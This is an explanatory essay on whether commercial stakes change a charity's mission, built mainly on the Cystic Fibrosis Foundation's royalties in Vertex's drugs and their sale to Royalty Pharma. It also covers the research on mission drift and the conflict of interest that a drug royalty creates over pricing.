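# When charities and trusts hold commercial stakes: whether the money changes the mission

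## How charities come to hold royalties and shares in drug companies

Some medical charities pay companies to develop drugs in return for a stake, which is a right to money from the company's success. It can take the form of shares, a claim on future shares or a percentage of a product's sales. This practice is called venture philanthropy, which Fielding (2011), in *Nonprofit Disease Foundation Investments in Biotechnology Companies*, defined as a nonprofit providing capital to a for-profit company. The charity usually asks for a say in the work as well. A few stakes have paid hundreds of millions of dollars, and the US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's stake in the drugs of Vertex Pharmaceuticals has paid about $4 billion.

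Sums of that size raise the question of whether the money changes what a charity does for the people it exists to serve. Drug charities have faced this question for about 25 years, and the OpenAI Foundation and other organisations whose giving depends on the value of AI companies now face it too.

### Why a charity would pay a company

According to Royalty Pharma's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of the largest buyer of drug royalties, universities and research institutes do the basic science and license it to industry. Biotechnology companies then use that science to develop compounds and run the early trials, after which they either sell the product themselves or license it to a large drug company. A charity that funds only university research therefore depends on companies choosing to work on its disease in the later stages.

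Drug companies had little commercial reason to work on cystic fibrosis. It is an inherited disease in which a faulty protein, CFTR, fails to move chloride properly across cell surfaces, so thick mucus builds up in the lungs. Scientists supported by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation found the gene in 1989. By 1998 the median predicted survival was still only 32 years, and no breakthrough treatment for the underlying cause was in development, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*. Bringing one drug to market then typically cost industry $400 million to $500 million and took 14 years, according to Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000). The market was only 25,000 to 30,000 Americans, according to Citeline's *The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*. Robert Beall, the foundation's chief executive, telephoned drug companies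 in search of a partner, and two called back.

A charity's money changes this calculation because it pays for the stage most likely to fail. If a search for compounds finds nothing, the company loses much less than if it had paid for the search itself. In slides on its cystic fibrosis programme, Vertex (2012) listed its reasons for taking the programme on, including the risk removed by the foundation's investment, the foundation's experts and trial network, and a good commercial match.

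Some of the foundation's help was in kind. Campbell (2018), in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*, described how its care centres and patient registry made trials in adults possible. The foundation also shared laboratory tests that used airway cells from lung transplant patients.

A small market has commercial advantages too, though they matter only once a drug works. Regulators protect drugs for rare diseases from competition for a time. Vertex reported seven years of exclusivity in the United States and ten in the European Union for its first cystic fibrosis drug. A company can also reach a small group of patients with a modest sales force and charge a high price per patient.

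### Grants, milestones, royalties, equity and royalty sales

A charity can put money into research on several different terms, and the terms decide whether it ever sees any of the money again.

| Instrument | How it works | What the charity gets, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The charity pays for research, usually at a university | Scientific results; normally no money back |
| Milestone payment | One party owes the other a fixed sum when a project reaches an agreed point, such as the first trial in patients | As payer, it spends in stages and only on progress; as recipient, it gets a single sum if the point is reached |
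| Royalty | The company pays a percentage of a drug's sales to whoever holds the right | Regular income from the first sale, often a decade or more after the charity paid; nothing if the drug never reaches the market |
| Equity | The charity buys shares in the company | Part ownership, which turns into cash when the charity sells the shares or the company pays dividends |
| Royalty sale | The charity hands its royalty to an investor | A lump sum now, in place of uncertain income later |

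A royalty and a shareholding carry different risks for a charity. Royalty Pharma's royalties, for example, entitle it to money from a drug's sales even if the company selling it is unprofitable. The holder bears none of the cost of making and marketing the drug. A shareholder's return depends on everything the company does, including its other drugs. Some charities invest on the same terms as commercial investors. Karen Harris of the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation said that her organisation expects market terms but can take more risk than a venture capital firm, according to Cure's *Is Venture Philanthropy Right for Your Startup*.

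Contracts often tie a charity's return to the sum it invested. According to Ledford's *Disease Charities Bargain for New Drug Profits* (2011), Ken Schaner, a lawyer who negotiates for charities, gave the example of a foundation entitled to six times what it put in. He thought a payout could in some cases reach $1 billion. Companies and universities resist such terms, and one lawyer for start-ups called some charities "aggressive and greedy". Some charities ask for less to keep a dispute from stalling the project.

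Charities use these contracts to secure more than money. Schaner told Ledford that he could not sleep the night after he closed the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's first large deal, because he worried that the company might lose interest and shelve the drug. He then devised what he called an interruption licence, under which the charity takes over the rights if the company abandons the project. A charity may want this right even if it does not want a royalty.

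### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The foundation's partner was Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company that used robots to test thousands of compounds a day on cells in laboratory dishes. Aurora had been building tests for the foundation since 1999 (BioCentury, *Foundation expands Aurora CF contract*, 2000). In May 2000 the two signed a five-year contract to find two or three drug candidates.

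The foundation now says that commitment was $40 million. Announcements at the time listed $30 million in research funding and early milestones, plus $16.9 million if the candidates succeeded. A $20 million gift from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation the year before helped fund the commitment. An analyst told the reporter Mary Welch that Aurora could regard the $30 million as virtually guaranteed, and Aurora's shares rose 21 percent in a day.

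Under its 2000 contract with Aurora Biosciences, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid a fee for access to Aurora's technology and covered the cost of a set number of Aurora's staff each quarter. It owed further payments for a working test, a confirmed "hit" (a compound that acts on the target), a "lead" worth refining, and a candidate fit for development. The public copy of the contract omits the sums. Both sides appointed members to a steering committee that controlled the budget and the yearly work plan. Aurora owned the results, but once the foundation had paid the milestones on a candidate, it received a licence to make and sell that drug for cystic fibrosis, and the parties were to divide later income from outside licensees.

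Vertex, a larger biotechnology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, bought Aurora in July 2001 and inherited the project. The foundation had started with a prospective licence to the drugs themselves. When it added $21 million over two years in May 2004, BioWorld described Vertex as holding the right to develop and sell any resulting drugs, with an unspecified financial return to the foundation. By the next extension in 2006, worth $22 million, that return was a royalty on net sales, BioWorld reported.

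The money went into potentiators, which help the faulty CFTR channel to open, and correctors, which raise the number of channels that reach the cell surface. One potentiator, VX-770, passed its preclinical tests in 2005 and became ivacaftor (brand name Kalydeco). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2012 as the first drug to treat the cause of cystic fibrosis. In its annual report for that year, Vertex described the market as patients aged six and older with one specific mutation, and most people with the disease still had no drug that treated its cause.

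By mid-2011 the foundation had paid about $75 million, roughly the sum of the $30 million, $21 million and $22 million it had announced. The total later reached $150 million, according to Endpoints News' *Vertex snares $75M windfall in revised CFF deal*.

In November 2014 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's drug-development affiliate sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion in cash, 22 times what the foundation had put in. Royalty Pharma borrowed $2.7 billion to pay for the purchase and called it the largest of a drug royalty to that date (Royalty Pharma, 2014). The sale covered Kalydeco and Vertex's later compounds, some still in trials, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014).

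Those later compounds account for most of the price. Kalydeco sold $464 million in 2014. Even a 12 percent royalty would have brought in only about $56 million a year, so the buyer was paying nearly 60 times current income. Royalty Pharma first approached the foundation in 2008, after promising early trial results for Kalydeco, but the talks failed. They resumed in earnest once a second drug, Orkambi, had passed its final-stage trials, according to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*, a repost of a 2020 Endpoints News article. By waiting, the foundation sold when there was much more evidence that the drugs would work, while the buyer still took on the risk that regulators would reject them or that sales would disappoint.

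The foundation kept paying Vertex after the sale, committing another $75 million plus $6 million a year for research under a revised agreement in 2016. The partnership went on to produce Symdeko and then, in 2019, Trikafta, a combination of three compounds that works for many more patients than Kalydeco.

### The tiered royalty and the $5.8 billion clause

Vertex's royalty is tiered, so the percentage changes as a year's sales pass set thresholds. The thresholds for the cystic fibrosis drugs are not public, but Royalty Pharma's *Pre-Quarterly Results Communication* (2026) includes the full schedule for another of its royalties, on GSK's lung drug Trelegy. GSK pays 6.5 percent on the first $750 million of a year's sales, 8 percent on the next $500 million, 9 percent on the next $1 billion and 10 percent on everything above $2.25 billion. On sales of $3 billion, the royalty is about $254 million,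 or 8.5 percent overall. Such tiers usually reset each January.

The royalty rate on the cystic fibrosis drugs also depends on their ingredients. Vertex pays a tiered royalty that runs from single digits to just above 10 percent on ivacaftor, lumacaftor and tezacaftor, and a flat 4 percent on elexacaftor. When a pill combines several of these, each ingredient counts for an equal share of the sales. Trikafta, which combines ivacaftor, tezacaftor and elexacaftor, has a blended rate of slightly over 9 percent. On every $100 of Trikafta sales, Vertex pays about $1.33 for elexacaftor and nearly $8 for the other two combined.

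Small differences in chemistry can greatly change the royalties owed under such a formula. Vertex's newest combination, Alyftrek, contains a modified form of ivacaftor in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces some hydrogen atoms. Royalty Pharma says this is still ivacaftor and that Vertex owes about 8 percent. Vertex has paid about 4 percent, and the companies are in a formal dispute.

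After the 2014 sale, the foundation still had a financial interest in Vertex's sales. Its agreements with the buyer, Royalty Pharma, entitled it to half of the royalties on any revenue above $5.8 billion in a calendar year. Royalty Pharma's 2014 announcement mentioned only the $3.3 billion in cash. The press reported the clause in 2020, and Royalty Pharma (2020) confirmed the 50 percent share and the threshold when it bought out the right that November. For six years, the foundation appeared to outsiders to have sold its whole interest, while it still stood to gain if Vertex's sales grew very large.

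In 2014 the $5.8 billion threshold was more than 12 times Kalydeco's sales and must have seemed remote. In 2019 Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs brought in over $4 billion, and during 2020 the company raised its forecast for the year to more than $6 billion. The foundation sold just as the clause was about to start paying, for $575 million upfront and possibly $75 million later. The two sales brought in $3.875 billion in total, or $3.95 billion if the later payment is made.

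Whether $575 million was a fair price is debatable. Umer Raffat, an analyst at Evercore ISI, called the deal a headscratcher. He valued the foundation's right at $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion, based on analysts' forecast at the time that the drugs' yearly sales would peak at $8.8 billion. He suggested that the foundation had received poor bids, lacked the skill to get full value, or expected a lower peak of about $7.5 billion to $7.8 billion.

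Later sales passed all of these forecasts. Vertex sold $3.1 billion of cystic fibrosis drugs in the last quarter of 2025, a pace of about $12.4 billion a year. With a royalty of 8 or 9 percent on the $6.6 billion above the threshold, the foundation's half would now be worth roughly $260 million to $300 million a year, so about two years of payments would equal the upfront payment of 2020. But the forecast the foundation had at the time was for sales of $6 billion, on which the clause would have paid it around $9 million for 2020. Any larger payment depended on a drug that had been on the market for a year.

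### How rare such stakes are, and how often they fail

In 2011, Ledford named the ALS Association, the Muscular Dystrophy Association and the Wellcome Trust among other charities that had demanded royalties on some projects. None has matched the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation. *Mapping the Landscape of Medical Venture Philanthropy*, published by Megan Shen and colleagues in October 2025, gives the best count of how many patient groups invest in companies. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers analysed profiles that 130 patient groups had written as members of TRAIN, a network that promotes venture philanthropy. Only 12 percent, or about 16 groups, reported investing in for-profit companies.

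The true share among all patient groups is probably lower, since the sample includes only organisations that had joined a network devoted to the idea. But the figure could also be too low if some groups left investments out of their descriptions of themselves. TRAIN has grown from just under 140 members in March 2024 to more than 180, but McCoy pointed to a 2023 report by the analytics firm IQVIA which suggests that such investments have been roughly flat for a decade. The groups in the sample consistently presented new treatments as patients' most urgent need, and they took an active part in financing and managing research.

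In 2000, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation made a firm commitment of $30 million to Aurora, a sum most groups could not afford. According to a 2022 review, *The involvement of rare disease patient organisations in therapeutic innovation*, most rare-disease organisations contribute between five figures and the middle six figures in a year.

Nobody knows how often these investments fail. McCoy and colleagues did not study failure rates, and McCoy told Penn LDI that even the total number of investments is unknown, because charities publicise successes while failed projects stall without publicity. His impression was that many had modest results and few had large ones, and he noted that published success stories tend to measure success by money invested or partnerships formed. The French charity AFM-Téléthon, for instance, backed early trials of olesoxime, a candidate drug for spinal muscular atrophy,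 at the company Trophos. The review *Societal participation in the development of orphan drugs* credits that support with making proof of concept possible, but proof of concept is well short of a treatment that patients can take.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's less famous deals are hard to trace. It agreed to pay the company AMRI up to $23.7 million over four years to search a library of more than 300,000 natural products for treatments, according to *Back to nature* in Drug Discovery News. When the foundation describes its venture philanthropy, it credits the strategy for Vertex's drugs and does not mention AMRI. The omission is weak evidence that the search failed, though it fits McCoy's point about what gets publicised.

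The best documented trouble came at Altus Pharmaceuticals, where the foundation put about $25 million into an enzyme to treat the pancreatic problems that cystic fibrosis causes. Altus admitted it could not afford the final-stage trial. The foundation then used its contractual rights to take over the patent licence and looked for another developer, and the enzyme ended up with Eli Lilly. The foundation later sold its royalty rights and spent the proceeds on research. Ledford does not give the sale price, so it is unclear whether the foundation recovered its $25 million. The enzyme went to the FDA in 2011, and the agency asked for further trials.

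## What it means to say that money changed a mission

A charity that receives billions of dollars will almost certainly hire more people, make larger grants and start new programmes. Critics may call that a change of mission, while the charity's directors may say they can now afford to carry out the original one. Here, mission change means a lasting difference in what an organisation does for its beneficiaries that its commercial stake explains and its purpose does not.

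"Lasting" excludes a single ill-judged press release. "What an organisation does" refers to its conduct, whatever its mission statement says, and includes omissions, such as failing to protest about a price when it would once have done so. A purpose explains a change if a charity with the same purpose and no stake would probably have made it too. A stake explains a change if the change depends on the money and would not have happened anyway because of a new chief executive, a recession or a fashion among funders.

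### What does not count as mission change

A conflict of interest exists as soon as a charity earns money from something it ought to judge impartially, even if the money never affects its judgment. In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley signed a $25 million research contract that gave the drug company Novartis the first bid on the plant biology department's discoveries and seats on its research review committee. *The Pitfalls of Profits*, by the economist Burton Weisbrod in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that scholars from Michigan State University reviewed the deal for two years and found no evidence that it had tainted Berkeley's research, but still advised universities to avoid such contracts. The scholars also reported a potential conflict of interest among administrators, which affected the tenure review of a professor who had criticised the deal.

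A charity that adopts a new strategy pursues the same aim by different means. When the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation hired Aurora in 2000, it began paying a company for work that charities usually left to universities, but it was still looking for a drug for the same patients. Some charities describe such arrangements in commercial terms. Anna Rose Welch (2015) reported in *Venture Philanthropy* that the president of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society said of its company partnerships, "it's not a grant, it's a business alliance". Derek Rapp, president of the diabetes charity JDRF, judged such deals by whether they make something happen that otherwise would not. A deal that passes Rapp's test is a strategy for pursuing the charity's purpose, even if the charity describes it in commercial terms.

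Growth does not count either, if the charity does more of the same for the same people. A new programme does not count if a change in the world made the old one obsolete. The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after a vaccine became available, and it held no stake that could explain the move.

### What researchers know about mission drift

Management scholars use a similar term, "mission drift", in several senses. The Philanthropist, a Canadian journal about charities, defines drift as a gradual diversion from a charity's stated purposes that its board usually fails to notice, and distinguishes it from a deliberate change of strategy. *From mission drift to practice drift* also treats drift as unintended, unnoticed and unwanted. By these definitions, a board that knowingly dropped a campaign to protect its royalties would not have drifted, but its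 patients would still have lost the campaign, and the decision would count as mission change.

Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define mission drift as a gap that outsiders see between an organisation's actions and its image. They call the existing concept poorly defined and argue that such a gap can be a useful adaptation. But outsiders can also see a gap because they misunderstood the organisation from the start, in which case nothing has changed for its beneficiaries.

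The evidence on whether commercial activity causes mission drift is mixed. Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner (2016), in *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like*, reviewed 599 works and judged the findings inconclusive for charities that provide services. Some researchers found that commercial income did no harm or even helped the mission. Others found a shift from community-building and advocacy towards service delivery, or fewer services for the poor. The negative findings came mostly from qualitative studies, while benefits were documented with every kind of method. The cause is also hard to isolate, because a charity that starts selling services tends to adopt business-style management too, and either could explain later changes.

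Worth's *How Non-Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* reports an analysis of 14 years of applications to a Canadian funder that helped nonprofits start commercial ventures. Over time, applicants tied their ventures more closely to their social goals, which is the opposite of mission drift. The result deserves some caution, since applicants had reason to write what the funder hoped to read.

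Most of this research is about charities that charge fees or sell services, so it applies to royalties and shares only by analogy. It does establish that other kinds of income can also change a mission, so a charity without a commercial stake still faces financial pressure. Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, concluded that commercial ventures are one of several paths to drift and not the most threatening. Ordinary gifts can also cause drift. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted altering priorities or goals to win a particular contribution. They also cite a 1966 study of programmes for blind people, which came to focus on employable adults because donors found them more appealing.

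### Silence, lobbying, ownership and wealth

A stake could change a charity's conduct in four ways. First, the charity may stop criticising the company. Royalty income rises with a drug's price, so a charity that won a price cut would reduce its own income. Discussing the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalty sale with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan asked, "Can the foundation turn around and say [the drug] costs too much?" The charity may fall silent without anyone ordering it, because staff who have worked beside a company for a decade may come to see its side.

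Lobbying is more active, with the holder pressing regulators to approve the company's product or insurers to pay for it. A disease charity might well do this without a stake because its members want the drug, so it is hard to tell whether money is a motive. The American Medical Association's deal with Sunbeam, a maker of small appliances, is a simpler case. In 1997 the association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's heating pads and humidifiers, hoping to earn millions of dollars. Its purpose as a doctors' association did not call for promoting one brand of heating pad. More than 2,700 members quit, Weisbrod writes, and the association paid over $10 million to settle Sunbeam's suit for breach of contract.

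Ownership brings duties to a business, its staff and its other investors, and these can displace charitable ones. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) point out in *The governance of social enterprises* that organisations which pursue a social mission through markets must account for two kinds of performance and answer to several groups at once. St. David's, a nonprofit hospital system in Texas, suffered a more practical harm after it formed a partnership with the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA in 1996. The US tax authority ruled that St. David's had given up clear control and so lost its right to tax exemption. A jury eventually restored the exemption, but the legal fight had used money meant for clinics for the poor.

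Wealth can change whom a charity serves and answers to, even after the charity has sold its stake. Grimes and colleagues propose that organisations with very little or very much money to spend freely are the most likely to change their core activities. Those with little must please their funders, while those with a great deal can indulge in undisciplined experiments. They illustrate this theoretical proposition with examples such as America Online's purchase of Time Warner when its own share price was at a record high.

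Wealth also makes a charity less dependent on its donors. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was raising about $130 million a year when it sold its royalties for $3.3 billion, or roughly 25 years of donations. Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014) repeated a New York Times warning that donors might see less need to give. A charity that no longer needs its donors can more easily ignore them, though this may not always leave its beneficiaries worse off, given how donors shaped programmes for blind people.

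### Comparing before, during and after

One can test whether a stake changed a mission by comparing what the organisation did before, during and after holding it, and by comparing the organisation with similar ones that held no stake over the same years. The first comparison shows whether a change coincided with the stake. The second helps separate the stake's effect from changes that affected everyone, such as a scientific advance or a new law. The expected timing and the alternative explanations depend on how the stake might have changed the mission.

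| Route | When the change should appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | While the charity holds the stake, fading after it sells | The charity never criticised prices, or thought private talks more effective |
| Lobbying | While the charity holds the stake, fading after it sells | Patients want the product, and charities without a stake also campaign for it |
| Ownership | Once the charity gains control or a large holding | The company's work itself serves the beneficiaries |
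| Wealth | From the sale or first large payment onward | The charity can now meet needs it could not afford to meet before |

The timing of a payment can undermine the accusation that money changed a charity's mission. After the FDA approved Vertex's drug Orkambi in July 2015, a patient argued in Truthout's *Nonprofit Foundation Rakes in Cystic Fibrosis Drug Revenues* that the foundation was zealously pushing the drug because of the $3.3 billion it stood to gain. But the foundation had sold its royalties for cash the previous November, so approval could not increase that sum. Its one remaining interest, the $5.8 billion clause, was far from paying anything at the time. An accusation of lobbying for money is stronger for the years before the sale.

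Koch and colleagues sampled 326 of the 1,601 public charities in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area and interviewed the leaders of 229 around 1980. They returned three times, and 155 charities with usable data remained in the mid-1990s. They asked managers what their organisations did before asking for the mission statement, so they could compare the two, and they found that the statements predicted actual activities well. Over time, charities' stated missions came to resemble those of the organisations they dealt with.

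That last finding complicates any comparison between charities. In *Windfall* (2015), the Rett Syndrome Research Trust, another disease charity, called the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation the gold standard for its field. If other charities copy the foundation's habits, they will resemble it even where a commercial stake produced those habits.

The test is weak for more basic reasons when charities hold stakes in drug companies. There are few such charities, and only one has earned billions, so a single forceful chief executive could account for a pattern. The charities also chose their own deals. Those that signed with companies were probably already more interested in drug development and more at ease with industry than those that did not, so a difference between the two groups may have existed before the deals.

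Even the best-documented case doesn't divide clearly into periods before and after the charity had a commercial stake. According to the magazine Proto (2013), the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation already had royalties from TOBI, an inhaled antibiotic it had helped develop in the 1990s. The $5.8 billion clause then gave it an interest in Vertex's sales until 2020, well after the main royalty sale.

Comparing a charity with its own past, or with peers that hold no stake, is more useful for rebutting the claim that money changed its mission than for proving it. If the charity behaved the same way before it had a stake, or if its peers did the same without one, the claim is much weaker. If only the charity with the stake changed, the change may still have had another cause. Proving that money was the cause would then take direct evidence, such as a contract term that restricts criticism or board minutes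 that give income as the reason for a decision.

### Hard cases

Suppose a charity cuts its patient services and moves the money into drug research. It may have done so because scientists have found the faulty gene and drugs are within reach, which fits its purpose, or because it now earns royalties. Often both reasons will apply. It then helps to know whether the charity also funds research that can never earn it anything, such as trials of off-patent drugs, and whether similar charities without stakes moved their money too. If the charity would have made the same choice without the royalties, its mission has not changed, although it still has a conflict of interest and patients whom the new drugs cannot help have still lost services.

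Almost any expansion fits a broad purpose, which also makes it hard to tell whether money has changed the mission. Critics accused the YMCA of abandoning poor neighbourhoods as it opened gyms in affluent ones. The YMCA replied that it exists to serve people of all incomes and that its upscale branches often subsidise memberships for poorer families. Weisbrod thought that a YMCA funded wholly by gifts and grants would probably not have expanded into affluent areas, but he offered no comparison to support this. A better measure would be the number of poor families the YMCA served before and after the new gyms opened.

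A charity may also have no earlier conduct to compare with its current conduct. Before Kalydeco, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had never had to decide whether to object to a price of about $300,000 a year. The only useful comparison is with other charities that faced a very expensive new drug.

### Whether the investing model is itself the problem

Venture philanthropy can be criticised even when it doesn't change how a charity behaves. In *Stop subsidizing Big Pharma*, Hinkes-Jones (2015) argued that the model privatises publicly funded research. A charity invests tax-exempt donations in a company that builds on public science, and the company sells the resulting drug without the price limits that, in his account, come with public funding. He objected that private donors and nonprofits thus make decisions that belong to public institutions. He added that nothing prevents a drug company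 from creating its own charity, funding research with tax-exempt money and selling itself the rights.

Hinkes-Jones saw a precedent in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities keep and license patents on federally funded research. He blamed the act for a race towards profitable drugs and for sloppier science. He proposed giving the National Institutes of Health more money, raised through higher taxes on the rich, and banning exclusive rights to patents that come from venture philanthropy.

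The claim about price limits is the weak point, because public funding has often come without them. Jacobin's *Bad Science* (2014) describes how Myriad Genetics charged $4,000 for a test for cancer-linked gene mutations that publicly funded researchers at the University of Utah had helped identify. Taking away exclusive rights also has a drawback. *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that before the Bayh-Dole Act the government owned some 28,000 patents and licensed very few of them. A company like Vertex would have had even less reason to risk its own money on a small market if rivals could copy the result at once.

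The evidence from universities supports his worry better. *Universities* (2018), an article in *Daedalus*, concludes that universities' behaviour over patents is hard to explain except as a pursuit of revenue. Universities have public purposes and a commercial stake in their patents, so they are a closer parallel to drug charities than the YMCA is. The dispute over the act continues, and Woodson (2026) reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has suggested that the government take a share of patent royalties. That would give the government the same interest in high drug prices that critics object to in a charity.

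Hinkes-Jones also doubted that curing very rare diseases is a good use of money. That objection applies to any cystic fibrosis charity, so it is not evidence that the foundation departed from its purpose.

Defenders reply that the returns serve that purpose. Denis Hadjiliadis, who directs the adult cystic fibrosis programme at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton that the foundation had set out to find a cure, and that patients would still have had Kalydeco even if the foundation had made no profit. This is a good explanation of why the foundation signed the contract in 2000, but it doesn't address how the foundation behaved once it had royalties to protect.

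Peter Kolchinsky, a biotechnology investor, argued in *Rethinking Venture Philanthropy After the Kalydeco Windfall* (2014) that the foundation had no leverage over Vertex's price but could use the $3.3 billion to speed up more than a dozen early competitors, which would make treatment better and cheaper. He thought the low sale price was a sign that the buyer, Royalty Pharma, expected this. By his estimate, Vertex kept about 55 percent of its drugs' after-tax profits and was worth $27 billion, so the 10 percent that Royalty Pharma bought should have been worth almost $5 billion. The inference is shaky, because Vertex's shareholders could foresee the same competition and the $27 billion would already reflect it. Competition also has not stopped Vertex's cystic fibrosis sales from growing many times over since 2014.

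His argument can at least be checked against the foundation's grants. If the returns served the original purpose, the foundation should have put substantial money into Vertex's rivals after 2014. Until 2020, any rival that took sales from Vertex would also have reduced the value of the foundation's remaining share.

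## Why a royalty gives a charity a conflict of interest

A charity with a royalty on a drug has a conflict of interest over the drug's price, even if the money never affects what the charity says.

### The standard definition

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard account of conflicts of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He described conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". He gave a patient's welfare as an example of a primary interest and financial gain as an example of a secondary one (quoted in Steinbrook 2004, *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*).

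In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, published a slightly different version in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its report on medicine and industry. The committee referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, where Thompson had referred to a tendency. Under this wording, a charity's position is enough to create a conflict, even if nobody can show that money swayed it or that money usually sways charities. The committee left motives out because outsiders can rarely work out why a person made a decision, let alone an institution, and because a serious inquiry into motives would be slow and intrusive.

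The committee also rejected the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, which implies that no real conflict exists until somebody misbehaves. It regarded most secondary interests as legitimate. Conflict policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, which can distort judgment just as badly.

The committee judges the severity of a conflict by criteria that include the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the decision maker's freedom, the number of people affected and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. A drug royalty can create a severe conflict by all of these criteria. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalties sold for about as much as 25 years of donations, and its partnership with Vertex had by then lasted over a decade. The charity also decides alone whether to speak about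 a drug's price.

### An institution's conflict and an individual's

If a charity's chief executive owned shares in Vertex, the charity could ask her to sell them or hand decisions about Vertex to a colleague. Handing over decisions doesn't remove the conflict when the charity itself holds the royalty, because every colleague works for the organisation that stands to gain. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report, concludes that no decision-maker inside such an institution is fully free of the conflict. Senior officials may also gain indirectly, since their reputations and jobs can depend on the institution's finances.

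Institutional conflicts are also easier to excuse, because officials can say, often correctly, that royalties serve the institution by paying for research and patient care. The committee thought that serious conflicts might escape review for this reason, and that the public would tolerate them more readily than a doctor's private gain.

The Institute of Medicine recommended that governing boards set up a standing committee on institutional conflicts, with at least one outside member and no members with relevant conflicts of their own. The board would publish the committee's annual report. Few institutions had anything close to this. In a survey of US medical schools that the Institute cites, only 38 percent of those that replied had a policy covering the school's own financial interests. Four in five of those policies covered royalties.

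### The argument about price

Applied to drug prices, the concern about royalties is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The charity earns more when the drug's price is higher.
2. A higher price can hurt the people the charity exists to serve.
3. Financial interests of this kind tend to sway judgment.
4. The charity's judgment about the price is therefore less reliable than it would be without the royalty.

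A charity with a royalty may be right when it calls a price fair, but outsiders learn little from this because it might say the same of an unfair price. Its complaint that a price is too high deserves more weight than the same complaint from a charity without a royalty, because it could lose income if the price fell.

### Whether the charity earns more at a higher price

Suppose a drug costs $300,000 a year and a charity holds a 10 percent royalty. The charity receives $30,000 a year for each patient. If the company halves the price, the charity loses $15,000 per patient, payers save $150,000, and the company loses the other $135,000. With 1,000 patients, the charity loses $15 million a year.

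This assumes that the number of patients stays the same. A royalty is a percentage of price times quantity, so halving the price leaves the charity no worse off if twice as many patients then take the drug. That is unlikely where insurers already pay for most eligible patients. But where a health service has refused to buy the drug, the charity would gain income if a lower price led the service to buy it. A royalty therefore gives a charity a reason to defend high prices in markets that already pay them and to support discounts in markets that would otherwise not buy the drug.

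The charity's interest also differs slightly from the company's. The company pays to make each extra dose, while the charity takes a percentage of sales without sharing that cost. The charity would therefore earn the most at a somewhat lower price than the company would choose, and more patients would be treated at that price. For a pill that costs very little to make, the difference is negligible.

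Contract terms can weaken or remove the link between price and income. A charity's financial interest in the price depends on the royalty rate on the next dollar of sales. A charity whose contract caps its return at six times its investment no longer gains from a higher price once it reaches the cap. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's interest in the price of Vertex's drugs was remote just after its 2014 sale and grew as sales approached the $5.8 billion threshold. A charity that sells its whole royalty for cash no longer gains from a high price, although before the sale a higher expected price raises what a buyer will offer.

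### Whether a higher price hurts patients

Patients without insurance may go without an expensive drug. Insured patients may have to pay part of the price, or their insurer may restrict who can have the drug. Patient groups have sometimes treated price as central to their work. For example, HIV groups helped bring down the cost of treatment by opposing the manufacturers, according to *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020).

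But a patient whose insurer pays the whole bill may hardly notice the price. The cost then falls on taxpayers and other people who pay premiums, few of whom have the disease. Most of the $150,000 saved in the example might therefore go to people the charity was not set up to help. The premise holds for some patients in some health systems, depending on who pays.

A charity could try to protect patients in its original contract. In *Finding a cure*, a law article prompted by Kalydeco, Readel favours contracts with tiered pricing, under which different buyers pay different prices. This could lower the price for patients who could not otherwise afford the drug, but the charity would still have a financial interest in what everybody else pays.

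### When a higher price serves the mission

A charity might accept that high prices do harm and still argue that its royalty income does more good. Whether this is right depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the share of each extra dollar charged that reaches the charity, *v* the good the charity does with each dollar it spends, and *h* the harm done by each extra dollar charged, after subtracting any good the company does with its own share, such as developing the next drug. If the company charges one more dollar, the charity does *r* × *v* of good with its part, at a cost of *h*. The higher price serves the mission only if

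*r* × *v* > *h*, which is the same as *v* > *h* / *r*.

At a 10 percent royalty, *v* must be more than ten times *h*. Both must be in the same unit, such as the value of a dollar to a beneficiary. In that unit, *h* is 1 if the people the charity cares about bear the full price, and 0.05 if they bear a twentieth of it. The table gives the value that *v* must exceed.

| Royalty rate | *h* = 1 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.05 |
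|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 percent | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

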